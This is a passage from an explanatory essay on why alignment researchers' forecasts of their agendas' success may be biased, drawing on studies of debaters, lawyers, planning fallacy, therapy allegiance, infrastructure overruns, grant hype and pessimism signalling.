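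Students who role-play lawsuits for small rewards may also be unusually easy to sway. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) looked for the effect in people who argue seriously and often. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the rules randomly assign teams to argue for or against each motion. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and may not do research. Just before they spoke, they answered questions with cash prizes for accuracy.

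Debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, for instance, the statement was about how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters assigned to support a motion rated statements that helped their side 7.2 points more likely to be true than their opponents did. Debaters also estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, and the gap was 5.9 points. This second estimate is closer to an estimate of an agenda's chances, because it depends on the strength of the case and leaves out the debater's own skill.

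The bias was hard to remove. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gaps were still 5.1 points on facts and 7.9 on winning, and most of the factual gap remained the next day. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Debaters with more than the median experience had a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but experience made no difference to their confidence in their side. Adjudicators predicted the bias fairly well, so it seems to persist even though the debating community knows about it.

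These effects were about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that earlier experimenters may have picked especially divisive topics, and that journals may have been more likely to publish large effects. If both sides move equally far from a neutral view, a gap of 6 or 7 points means each side is off by only 3 or 4.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a much larger gap. Spamann randomly assigned law students to play petitioner's counsel, respondent's counsel or a judge in a mock Supreme Court argument, then asked them who would win. More than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those representing the respondent. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding them to answer as a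 "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

The two results are closer than they look. Spamann counted people who named a winner, and in a close case, shifting everyone's probability by a few points can push many of them across 50%. Similarly, if a survey asks researchers whether their agenda will succeed by 2035, a small bias in belief could produce a large majority for "yes".

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to a researcher with ten years in a field, who has far more at stake than a debater and far longer to build a one-sided case. Time alone may not increase bias, though. In one of Spamann's semesters, students learned their role five days ahead, and their bias was smaller than that of students who had only half an hour. This comparison wasn't randomized, and the early group also read more about the case. Researchers also run experiments that can fail, while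 debaters never find out whether the motion was right. It is safest to conclude only that being assigned a side makes people more optimistic about it, even when they would earn money by being accurate.

### Wanting it to be true or arguing for it

Participants in the role experiments both want their side to win and spend time building a case for it, two things that usually go together. Which one causes the bias affects who is likely to be biased. If wanting to win is enough, everyone whose salary or reputation depends on an agenda should be biased, including the finance director. But if the bias comes from building the case, it should be worst in the people who write the papers and give the talks.

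Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, offers a simple model of pure wanting. Let $p$ be the probability that the evidence supports and $\pi$ the probability that the person believes. Then

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \psi\,(b-a)$$

where $b$ is the person's payoff if the agenda succeeds, $a$ is their payoff if it fails, and $\psi$ is how strongly payoffs affect their beliefs. A positive $\psi$ makes someone an optimist and a negative one a pessimist. The stake acts like an extra piece of evidence, so the bias grows with the stake and matters less as the real evidence gets stronger. If the last term is large enough to double the odds, an even chance becomes 67%, but 90% only becomes 95%.

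In this model, choosing an agenda changes how good it looks to the researcher. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of success for each of two agendas. A researcher who joins one acquires a stake in it and now gives it a 67% chance, while still giving the other 50%. Had they joined the other, they would have preferred that one by the same amount. If a third agenda then appears with a true chance of 60%, the researcher will think it worse than their own and won't switch. A pessimist has the opposite bias and starts to see any agenda as a mistake once they choose it.

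Mayraz cites an experiment by Klein and Kunda (1992) in which people rated the ability of a player in a history quiz. Those who expected the player to be a teammate gave considerably higher ratings than those who expected an opponent. Nobody had to argue for anything, so wanting the player to be good seems to have been enough to raise the ratings.

But in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), a review of experiments that made an outcome more or less desirable and then measured people's expectations, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found surprisingly little good evidence that desire raises expectations directly. The clearest effects came from games of chance, in which people guessed whether the next card drawn would win or lose them money. They guessed the winning card too often, but there was much less sign of a bias when experimenters asked for probabilities instead.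 Someone who has to guess at random may as well guess the outcome they'd like, so a hopeful guess doesn't show a hopeful belief. Krizan and Windschitl did not rule out an effect of desire, and they discussed indirect ways it might raise expectations, such as a biased search for evidence.

The debating results fit an indirect route better. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into thinking of arguments for their own side, which partly explained the shift in their beliefs. The debaters seem not to have allowed for how one-sided their search was. The mock trials of the 1990s also fit this route. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, note that in the first of these trials each side recalled more of its own arguments than of its opponent's.

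People can stay biased after their role ends, which is further evidence that wanting a particular result doesn't fully explain the bias. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Glöckner and Engel had participants act as prosecutor or defence counsel in a criminal case, then predict the verdict after they had stopped acting in that role. Their predictions were still biased, even though they had nothing to gain from either verdict by then and were offered a large reward for accuracy. Spamann therefore avoids the term "motivated reasoning" and thinks people more likely fit the evidence into a coherent story, which they keep believing after the motive is gone. If so, paying researchers to be accurate or moving them to another job won't immediately undo the bias, and researchers who leave an agenda may keep some of their optimism about it for years.

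More research may not reduce this bias. Mayraz's model implies that better information shrinks it, but *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that giving negotiators more background on a dispute made their judgements of a fair outcome more self-serving. Clear evidence should leave less room for bias, but a large amount of ambiguous evidence gives people more material for a one-sided case. Much of the evidence about alignment agendas is ambiguous, because it comes from current models and people disagree about what it implies for much more capable ones.

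### Why people expect to finish early

A researcher can also give dates that are too early without misjudging any evidence about whether the agenda works. People regularly underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses and other work, then recorded when they did. Most finished later than they had predicted. When students thought aloud while making a prediction, they talked mainly about how they planned to do the work and seldom about how long such work had taken them before. They remembered missing earlier deadlines, but explained each miss by something unusual, such as a computer failure, that had no bearing on the next project. When the experimenters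 had students connect their past experience to the task at hand, the optimism disappeared.

Researchers working on an agenda can picture each step of their plan succeeding. Their last three projects may each have taken twice as long as planned, but they can point to specific causes, such as the loss of a key engineer on one and a wait for computing time on another. These explanations may be true, but it is a mistake to expect that nothing similar will happen again.

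Buehler, Griffin and Ross also had other people predict when someone would finish. These observers gave later dates than the people doing the work, and relied more on how the person had done in the past. But their dates were too late, which weakens the case for asking outsiders. The people doing the work knew things about it that the observers didn't, and some of that knowledge was a good reason for confidence.

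Wanting to finish can make the planning fallacy worse. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found that people with a financial reason to finish a task early made more optimistic predictions. These people paid more attention to their plans and less to their past experience, which is another case of desire affecting which evidence people use.

Nearly all students who miss their thesis deadline eventually finish, so the only question is when. A research agenda can also fail completely, and a careful plan provides little information about whether it will. The planning fallacy is therefore better evidence of bias in researchers' predicted completion dates than in their estimated probabilities of eventual success. Professionals' schedules can slip too, as late clinical trials show.

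### When researchers test what they believe in

Commitment may also affect researchers' results, which others then use as evidence. The best-known example is in psychotherapy, where many trials compare two therapies and the people running them have often invented one, trained in it or publicly supported it. A preference for that therapy is called researcher allegiance. Reviewers rate it from what the investigators have written and done, then check whether the favoured therapy does better.

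Commitment usually changes what researchers believe about their work. Thomas Munder and colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses in *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2013) and found a moderate correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and the results of their trials. Earlier work by Lester Luborsky and colleagues (1999) had reported a far stronger correlation, which would make it possible to predict most trial results from the investigators' allegiances. The moderate figure is safer to use because it draws on much more evidence.

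Researchers' allegiance to a therapy can correlate with better results without biasing them. Investigators may prefer a therapy because earlier patients did well on it, in which case the therapy's quality explains both the preference and the new result. To test this, Munder and colleagues (2012) looked at therapies for post-traumatic stress that earlier research had found about equally effective. Allegiance still correlated with better results, so real differences between therapies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

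Another possibility is that enthusiasts deliver their favourite therapy better, perhaps by training therapists more carefully and supervising them more closely, so that patients really do recover faster. The trial's results would then be accurate, but a clinic without those enthusiasts shouldn't expect to match them. Bias in the ordinary sense would include giving the rival therapy too few sessions, or reporting only the measures on which the favourite did well.

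Alignment research has a similar problem. A team that spends months tuning its own method and an afternoon on the baseline will find that its method performs better. The team may sincerely believe the result and use it to estimate when the agenda will succeed. Psychotherapy has hundreds of trials run by people with different loyalties, so reviewers can measure how loyalty affects the results, but many alignment methods have been tested only by the people who proposed them, which leaves reviewers no independent results to compare.

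### Safety research inside AI companies

Many alignment researchers work for companies that build the systems they are trying to make safe. Some people in the field think this badly distorts the researchers' judgement. The company has reasons to reward safety work that also improves its products. If a method works on today's models, nobody gains much by asking whether it would fail on far more capable ones. Staff can also come to dismiss outside critics because they haven't seen the company's internal results. This would bias both how researchers search for evidence and how they judge it, since they would be ignoring the people most likely to find fault with their agenda.

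Critics say that a typical AI company employee underestimates both how fast AI capabilities will progress and how many alarming alignment failures will occur. Underestimating alignment failures is consistent with motivated belief. Underestimating progress is weaker evidence of it, because many people with no connection to an AI company have done the same. Both claims rest on personal impressions of colleagues rather than scored forecasts, so they can't show how large the distortion is.

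A common reply is that critics outside the companies are biased in the opposite direction. Self-selection into the field already makes them more likely to be pessimistic about AI, and they spend their time with people who agree. A sceptic who has argued for years that current methods will fail also has a position to defend, and would find it awkward if those methods worked. The role experiments apply to this person too, since counsel for both the prosecution and the defence were biased.

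Some who accept both criticisms advise spending time in each group and correcting for both. This is a sensible way to hear more arguments, but it doesn't justify averaging the two groups' estimates. If company researchers expect an agenda to succeed in 5 years and its critics expect it to take 40, the midpoint is right only if the two groups are wrong by similar amounts. The midpoint also depends on which groups are compared, so anyone can look moderate by choosing a sufficiently extreme opposing group.

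## How fundraising and recruitment shape what researchers say

Motivated reporting, unlike the effects of selection and commitment, would disappear if researchers answered anonymously and nobody's money depended on the answer. If a researcher who wrote "seven years" in a grant proposal would then say 15, the eight-year difference is due to motivated reporting. If they would still say seven, they believe it, even if selection or commitment led them to that belief.

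The test needs answers that are anonymous and given with no money at stake. Anonymity alone isn't enough when funders will read the answers, as with O'Brien and colleagues' survey. A researcher with no money at stake may still slant a signed answer to avoid embarrassing a supervisor.

A researcher can fail the test without lying. Someone who writes that an agenda "could succeed within five years" may privately put the chance of that at 10%. The sentence is true, but readers will mostly remember the five-year timeline.

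### Delusion and deception in construction

This test is hard to run on grant applicants, so the best evidence comes from large construction projects, where people eventually learn the true cost. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) distinguishes delusion, an honest mistake, from deception, deliberate distortion to get a project approved. Unlike a deluded planner, a deceptive one would give a different forecast anonymously.

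Planners' forecasts are too hopeful. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports that 1,603 projects cost 39% more on average than planners had estimated when they decided to build. Rail lines cost 40% more than planned and delivered 66% of the forecast benefits.

Honest optimists would produce overruns too, and in 2003 Flyvbjerg and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued about whether optimism or deception was the cause. Flyvbjerg thought that experts who made the same mistake for decades must be making it on purpose. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo replied that people often fail to learn from their own and others' mistakes. Later, after Kahneman interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York, he and Flyvbjerg agreed that both explanations are right, and that deception matters more when the stakes and political pressure are high.

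Some planners admit to deception. A consultant once asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer answered that if they gave the true costs "nothing would be built". A planner in Britain told interviewers that planners often know a budget is too low, but that local politicians don't want to hear it because a high figure reduces the chance of national funding. Interviews probably understate delusion, though, because people can't report that they are too hopeful if they don't know it.

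Comparing rail with road forecasts is a rough substitute for the anonymity test. Rail projects usually compete with one another for limited national money, while road agencies tend to receive a block grant that they divide themselves. Rail planners therefore gain more from a flattering forecast. In a study of 234 projects, people named "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of rail projects and for none of the road projects. Planners also build roads more often, which gives them more practice and could explain part of the difference in accuracy, but lack of practice wouldn't lead people to say that the slant was deliberate.

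The Sydney Opera House shows how large deception can be compared with ordinary error. Its first budget was 7 million Australian dollars, and its final cost was 102 million. According to the architect's son, politicians had published a budget that was an eighth of the real one. If so, motivated reporting accounts for a factor of eight in the overrun, and ordinary error for a factor of about two. The son had an obvious reason to blame the politicians, since the public had blamed his father.

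Alignment researchers are mostly like rail planners, because they compete for discretionary grants. Their funders may be harder to fool than a transport ministry, since the field is small and many grantmakers know the research well. But a ministry can see whether the trains are running, and it is much harder to tell whether an alignment agenda has reached its goal. The size of construction overruns is therefore weak evidence of how much alignment researchers exaggerate.

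### When exaggeration pays

An applicant who promises early success has a better chance of a grant now but may lose credibility later. Suppose five applicants compete for one grant worth 100 to the winner, and each has a 20% chance if all are honest. One of them could raise their own chance to 30% by promising results in five years when they expect to need ten, which would increase their expected winnings by 10. If they won, they would lose credibility worth 80 when they broke the promise. The expected loss is 30% of 80, or 24, which is more than the gain, so they would do better to be honest.

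This assumes that the cost arrives at once and that they can't escape it. More generally, exaggeration pays when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,G > p_1\,d\,n\,h\,C$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of winning with an honest and an exaggerated promise, $G$ is the value of the grant and $C$ is the loss of credibility. The other three terms shrink that loss:

- $d$ is the weight the applicant gives today to a cost that arrives years later;
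- $n$ is the chance that anyone can show that the promise failed;
- $h$ is the chance that the applicant is still there to take the blame.

If $d$, $n$ and $h$ are each a half, the expected cost of exaggerating falls from 24 to 3, and the benefit easily exceeds it. Long horizons lower $d$. Vague goals lower $n$, because a researcher who promised "reliable" interpretability can argue about what reliable means. Staff turnover lowers $h$. Infrastructure also has long horizons and turnover. A large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from planning to opening, but a politician may face an election within four.

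The penalty $C$ for a wrong forecast may also be small. A reader of *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay about AI progress, commented that forecasters can easily avoid blame for false predictions and claim credit for true ones. If so, they have an incentive to make bold forecasts, because a lucky one might make them well known.

Rivals who exaggerate add to the pressure. If the other four applicants all promise five years, an honest applicant's chance might drop to 10%, and exaggerating would restore it to 20%. The gain is still 10, but the expected loss before any shrinking is now 16 rather than 24. Credibility also matters less, because a broken promise looks normal when everyone has broken one. If all five exaggerate, each has the same 20% chance as when all were honest, but the funder knows less.

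Good intentions can make exaggeration worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe promoters who believe their project will benefit society and feel entitled to do anything to get it built, including manipulating the forecast. A researcher who thinks their agenda could prevent human extinction has an even better excuse to exaggerate. But exaggeration may divert money from an agenda that would have done more good, so a researcher who cares about the outcome and knows their judgement could be wrong has a reason to be honest that a property developer lacks.

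### Funders who discount every claim

A funder who knows that applicants understate how long their work will take might assume they all halve their estimates, and double every figure to compensate. Suppose two agendas both need ten years. If one applicant says five and the other honestly says ten, the funder reads these as ten and 20. The honest applicant loses the grant and will probably say five next time. Once everyone does this, "five years" means ten and the funder is right on average. But newcomers who don't know the convention lose out, and outsiders who read the proposals will take the estimates literally.

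Britain's Department for Transport applies a discount of this kind, called an optimism bias uplift. It raises cost estimates by a standard percentage that depends on the type of project and how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. For a rail project with an even chance of going over budget, the uplift is 40%. If a line will cost £140 million, a promoter who submits an estimate of £100 million therefore gets the correct budget, while one who submits £140 million has the estimate raised to £196 million, which makes the line look like bad value.

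The department has also proposed that local authorities pay at least 10% of a project's cost and a share of any overrun. This is fairer to honest applicants because it makes exaggerating more expensive.

NASA's managers successfully corrected for their engineers' optimism during the Apollo programme. The engineers first estimated $10 billion, then raised it to $13 billion after managers complained that they had assumed everything would work. The managers asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg gives this as the main reason Apollo finished on budget, although a bigger budget is also easier to meet. NASA was adjusting one estimate for one programme, so the correction didn't take funding away from a rival who had estimated honestly.

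Discounting every applicant's claims by the same amount also fails when some exaggerate more than others, because those who exaggerate most still look best. Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the unfittest", since the projects that look best on paper win approval and tend to have the most inflated forecasts. Even when every proposal is sincere, funders who choose the most promising ones will choose too many overestimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Showing that funded proposals are too optimistic therefore doesn't show that the applicants misreported anything.

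### What funders and recruits want to hear

The value of funding an alignment agenda depends roughly on the product of three probabilities: that dangerous AI arrives in the period the applicant is worried about, that it then causes a catastrophe, and that the agenda prevents it. Raising each by a quarter, say from 40% to 50%, from 20% to 25% and from 8% to 10%, nearly doubles the apparent value of the grant. A funder who checks the figures one at a time may find none of them outrageous.

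So a funder may reward "my agenda will work soon", "AI is coming soon" and "the problem is grave" at once. The first two claims are linked, because an applicant who says that AI will arrive in five years can't easily ask for money for an agenda that needs 15. Making one estimate earlier therefore creates pressure to make the other earlier too. In 2023, OpenAI set a four-year target for alignment and warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade. Planning to meet a deadline is sensible, but a date chosen to fit the deadline provides little evidence about how long the work will take. One warning sign is that an agenda's expected completion date keeps getting earlier as AI forecasts do, without new results to explain the change.

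Recruitment has a similar effect, because recruiters must make the work look both urgent and tractable. Few people will give up a good job for a problem that can wait or that nobody can solve. Recruits also want to make a difference, so they have less reason to join an agenda that would succeed without them. A recruiter who privately gives the agenda a 2% chance of success has a reason to say 20%, while one who gives it 95% has a reason to sound less sure. Recruitment may therefore push stated chances towards the middle rather than always upwards.

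New staff learn the truth sooner than funders do, because they hear their colleagues' private doubts within weeks. They can leave and warn others, which should restrain recruiters, but by then they may have moved cities and turned down other offers. Flyvbjerg recounts how the film director Elia Kazan exploited the same problem by rushing to build sets and start shooting, so that the studio would already have spent too much to cancel.

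Exaggeration by one generation of researchers can become sincere belief in the next, because the people who join are the ones who found the pitch convincing. The people who make the pitch may come to believe it too, as the debaters did when they had to argue for a randomly assigned side. The anonymity test would detect no motivated reporting in either group, even though motivated reporting had caused much of their optimism.

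### Do incentives explain short AI timelines?

In 2019, some critics argued that incentives like these had made forecasts of AGI too early. Their subject was the arrival of AI rather than the success of any alignment agenda, but the reasoning is the same:

1. People who promise early success get more money, so researchers feel pressure to say that AGI is near.
2. Fear that a rival will get there first adds to the pressure.
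3. Some organizations say that their reasons for expecting AGI soon are secret, because publishing them could speed it up, so nobody outside can check.
4. The field discourages its critics, so people hear too few objections.
5. Stated dates for AGI are therefore probably too early.

The first two premises have good historical examples. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a huge European grant but came nowhere near that goal. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed the United States by promising intelligent computers. After the project fell short, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to get government money.

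The third premise is weaker, because an organization that really had dangerous knowledge would also keep it secret. The claim could therefore be true even though secrecy makes it impossible to check.

For the fourth, the critics cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not produce general intelligence. He said his colleagues in AI at MIT didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. More recent sceptics of deep learning have been told to offer a better method or stop complaining. If sceptics may object only when they have a better method, each objection also gives people a new reason to expect AGI.

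The critics called all this a scam, but they mostly meant motivated belief and didn't think most people were consciously lying. Their opponents complained that "scam" suggests something worse. The anonymity test would help by showing how much of the optimism people privately share.

Opponents also replied that other biases push forecasts of AGI later. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders had cut their budgets, and regarded distant dates as the respectable, scientific view. Someone could list these pressures and argue just as convincingly that the forecasts were too late. The critics answered that their own case was stronger, but neither side had measured anything. One opponent suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a better way to settle the question than collecting more anecdotes.

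A second reply was that a motive to exaggerate makes testimony weaker but doesn't make it evidence against the claim. Suppose a company would announce that AGI is near 90% of the time whether or not it is true. The announcement then gives listeners no reason to change their minds, and they might already have thought that AGI is near. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it isn't, someone who started at 50% should move to 60%. The critics seem to have partly accepted this. They said that they would have written something different, or nothing, if they had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing, which means that much of their conclusion rested on those arguments and not on incentives.

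AI progress since 2019 counts against that conclusion. One participant who had sympathized with the critics admitted six years later that the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Those incentives may still have been real, and may have accidentally improved the forecasts of an overcautious field.

Incentives also don't easily explain how quickly opinions change. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about early AGI in 2025, followed by a sudden shift in early 2026, when many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress as AI improves AI. Researchers needed funding just as much in both years. A steady incentive could make every forecast somewhat too early, but it can't explain why forecasts swung in both directions. New evidence or a change of mood probably caused the swings.

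### Promotional language in grant applications

The wording of grant applications provides the closest thing to a direct measurement of how funding affects researchers' claims. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, searched 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found 139 adjectives that often served as hype, meaning that a writer could remove them or use a neutral word without losing information. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Some, such as "dire", stress how bad a problem is, and others, such as "easy" and "effective", stress how practical the solution is. Applicants in medicine, too, seem to want their work to look urgent and tractable.

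Millar and colleagues had only successful applications to study, so they couldn't tell whether hype helps win funding. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, compared more than 11,000 funded and rejected applications to the NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. After they adjusted for applicants' records and other differences, an extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of funding. These words make up only about 1% of a typical application, so an extra point would roughly double their number. Without the adjustments, funded NIH applications contained 0.93% promotional words and rejected ones 0.89%, a difference of three or four words in an application of average length.

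Applicants who asked for the most money used more promotional words than those who asked for the least. This is consistent with people exaggerating more when more is at stake, but bigger projects may also merit stronger language. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that applications with more promotional words drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, and that their funded projects led to papers in more prominent journals, so applicants who call their work "novel" may be right.

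These studies also don't show that promotional words win grants. Peng and colleagues replaced such words with neutral synonyms, and a language model then rated most of the applications as less positive. No reviewer saw the altered versions, so the experiment can't show whether any funding decision would have changed.

Applicants may also be copying the funder's language. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) found 138 of the same 139 adjectives in the NIH's own calls for applications. Someone who reads that the agency wants "transformative" research will probably describe their own that way. This wording is motivated, but the agency knows where it came from and is unlikely to take it as a forecast.

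Since 2023, the words in a proposal may not be the applicant's own, and adjectives chosen by a language model are even weaker evidence of what the applicant believes. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) examined 221,425 funded abstracts from three American and British agencies and found that words typical of language models became 27–54% more common after the release of ChatGPT. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals by the same researchers at two US universities. Heavier use of language models was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the National Science Foundation.

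None of these teams compared applicants' claims with their private expectations, and the adjectives applicants use don't show whether their dates or probabilities are honest. A researcher can call an agenda "urgent" and "transformative" while giving an honest date for its success, or halve the time they expect it to take without using any such words.

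## Pessimism as a signal

Researchers who need money have reason to promise early success, but researchers can also benefit from sounding gloomy. An example of pessimism signalling is a researcher who privately gives their agenda a 40% chance of success but tells a conference audience 15%.

Researchers have at least five reasons to signal pessimism. Doubt looks rigorous, because finding flaws seems to take more knowledge than hoping for the best. In a group whose most respected members are gloomy, a hopeful newcomer may look naive. A low forecast makes any later success more impressive. Researchers can show independence from AI companies by doubting that the companies' safety methods will work. And if a problem looks neglected, the few people working on it have a better case for funding.

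These motives affect different estimates. A researcher who wants to be held to a low standard has reason to sound pessimistic about their own agenda, while one who wants the problem to look neglected has reason to sound pessimistic about everyone else's. A researcher who wants to show independence needs to sound pessimistic only about the companies' work. Interpreting a researcher's pessimism therefore requires knowing what it is about and who the audience is.

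### Sincere pessimism and sincere caution

Most gloomy statements are probably not signals. Some people believe what they say, and others deliberately give a date they are confident of meeting. Suppose that three researchers each mention 16 years:

| | Best guess | Public answer | Anonymous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere pessimism | 16 years | "Probably 16 years" | "Probably 16 years" |
| Sincere caution | 10 years | "I'm 75% sure it will take less than 16" | "I'm 75% sure it will take less than 16" |
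| Pessimism signalling | 10 years | "Probably 16 years" | "Probably 10 years" |

The cautious researcher's two numbers are consistent. If their best guess is 10 years and their uncertainty has a standard deviation of one doubling, there is a 75% chance that the agenda will take less than about 16 years. Sixteen years may also be the best estimate to give in public. If each year of lateness embarrasses a researcher three times as much as each year of earliness, they minimize their expected embarrassment by naming the date they have a 75% chance of meeting. Giving that date is honest if they explain what it means, but it becomes signalling if they leave out the "75% sure" so that listeners will take 16 years as their best guess.

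Sincere pessimism can still be biased. People who spend every day stuck on a hard problem may come to think it is harder than it is, and known sceptics have a position to defend. Both biases affect what researchers believe, so they would give the same pessimistic answers anonymously.

### Do critics look cleverer?

In a 1983 paper called "Brilliant but Cruel", the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether being critical makes people look intelligent. According to The Dish (2014), a blog that quoted an interview with her, she took two book reviews by the same critic from *The New York Times*, removed the critic's name, and edited each review into a positive and a negative version. She asked 55 students to judge the reviewer's intelligence. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", as Amabile put it, and more competent, but also less warm and more cruel.

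Amabile also studied whether people become more critical when they have something to prove. A chapter in Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller's *Creativity at Work* (2020) describes two experiments that she and a co-author published in 1982. People judged others' work more harshly when the experimenters had made them feel insecure about their intellect, or when they expected an audience of higher status. A junior alignment researcher presenting to well-known senior ones may be in both situations. The audience effect is what we would expect from signalling, although a nervous person may also see more faults.

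Harsh judges aren't necessarily more accurate. The same chapter reports a study in which circus professionals predicted how well audiences would like new acts. Managers were harsher than the people who create acts, but they were no more accurate than laypeople and less accurate than creators judging their peers' acts. Creators overrated their own acts, however. The chapter attributes part of the creators' advantage to their practice at generating ideas, so harshness may not have caused the managers' errors.

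Later research found that criticism can damage a reviewer's credibility. In *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) asked people to rate the credibility of consumer reviewers, including their expertise and trustworthiness. In the first study, with 347 students, a reviewer who gave a blender one star scored 3.60 on average, compared with 4.31 for one who gave it five. Kim and Goodman think this happens because people expect reviews to be positive and distrust a reviewer who breaks the norm.

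To test this explanation, they compared products that people usually like with services that people expect to be bad. For batteries and chocolates, negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive reviewers 4.61. For public parking and the office that issues driving licences, the scores were practically the same, at 4.21 and 4.24, so negative reviewers were no longer at a disadvantage but had no advantage either.

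The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Readers may expect a newspaper critic to find fault and a shopper to be satisfied, and they can think a critic intelligent without trusting the verdict. If alignment researchers expect pessimism from one another, Kim and Goodman's results suggest that a pessimistic researcher will lose no credibility, while Amabile's suggest that the researcher may seem more intelligent. But all these reviewers were judging things they hadn't made, so the experiments are better evidence about researchers who criticize the field or a rival agenda than about those who are pessimistic about their own. An audience might take a researcher's pessimism about their own agenda as a sign that the work is bad.

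### Lowering predictions before a result

People also become more pessimistic when they are about to find out how they did. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006) reviews a study in which students predicted their score on the same exam four times. Weeks before the exam, they predicted higher scores than they later got. After taking it, and again shortly before the professor returned the papers, their predictions were realistic. As the professor called out names, they predicted significantly lower scores than they had received.

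People also become more pessimistic about medical risks when they expect to be tested. Experimenters told students that 20% of people tested positive for a serious but fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students who expected to take the test put their own risk significantly above 20%, and their estimates rose over time, unlike those of students who didn't expect a test.

The possibility of a loss seems to matter most. In another study, students heard that the university had undercharged 25% of them and would soon bill those students $78. Students who were short of money were more likely than others to predict that they would get a bill. When students heard that the error would lead to a refund instead, both groups put their chances of getting one at about 25%.

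These students may have been protecting themselves from disappointment rather than trying to impress anyone. James Shepperd explained in the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996) that a bad outcome is much less unpleasant when people expect it. *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) similarly found that, among students with the same exam performance, those who had predicted higher scores felt worse after learning their results. A low prediction can therefore benefit someone who never tells anybody about it.

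In *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions* (2005), Shepperd, Grace and colleagues asked students why they had lowered predictions in the past. Of the 96 who gave a usable reason, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment and 26% mentioned anxiety or insecurity about their score. Another 11% said they had learned something new.

The same team then ran an experiment to see whether anxiety causes the drop. Each of 108 students drank a cup of decaffeinated coffee and took a 40-question verbal test. Some expected their score in three days and others within minutes. The experimenters also told some students that the coffee had been strong and might make them jittery. Among students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated, those waiting three days were optimistic and those about to see their score were not. But students who were told it was strong, and so could blame their nerves on it, were optimistic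 however long they had to wait.

That result is hard to explain as signalling. The students about to get their scores had the same audience whatever they were told about the coffee, so a wish to look modest should have affected them equally in either case. They seem to have taken their anxiety as evidence that they had done badly. In the terms used for researchers' estimates, this is mostly a change in belief.

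People can also lower their predictions because they have better information. *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* followed Californians during the month before a vote on legalizing cannabis. As the vote approached, well-informed voters were likely to lower their expectations that the measure would pass, and it failed.

An alignment researcher might brace like this the week before a major experiment finishes. The effect should be weaker for an agenda with a ten-year horizon, because no result is imminent. Carroll and colleagues also found that people stay more optimistic when they think they can control the outcome. Researchers have some control over their own agendas but almost none over the arrival of advanced AI, so they might be hopeful about their work and gloomy about AI's arrival without signalling anything.

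### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The closest evidence on group norms in alignment is the 2024 survey of about 125 researchers by Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, a company that also works on alignment. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement twice on a five-point scale, first worded as "I think" and later as a claim about what the alignment community believes. The survey team could then compare people's own views with the views they attributed to colleagues.

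Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. People in this field usually consider early AGI bad news because it leaves less time for alignment. Respondents were also significantly more hopeful about making major progress on alignment before AGI than they thought others were, although they generally doubted the field was on track.

Respondents accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues would find promising. But they thought the group was more pessimistic about AGI dates and progress than its members' answers showed. They also expected their colleagues to see alignment research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, when most did not.

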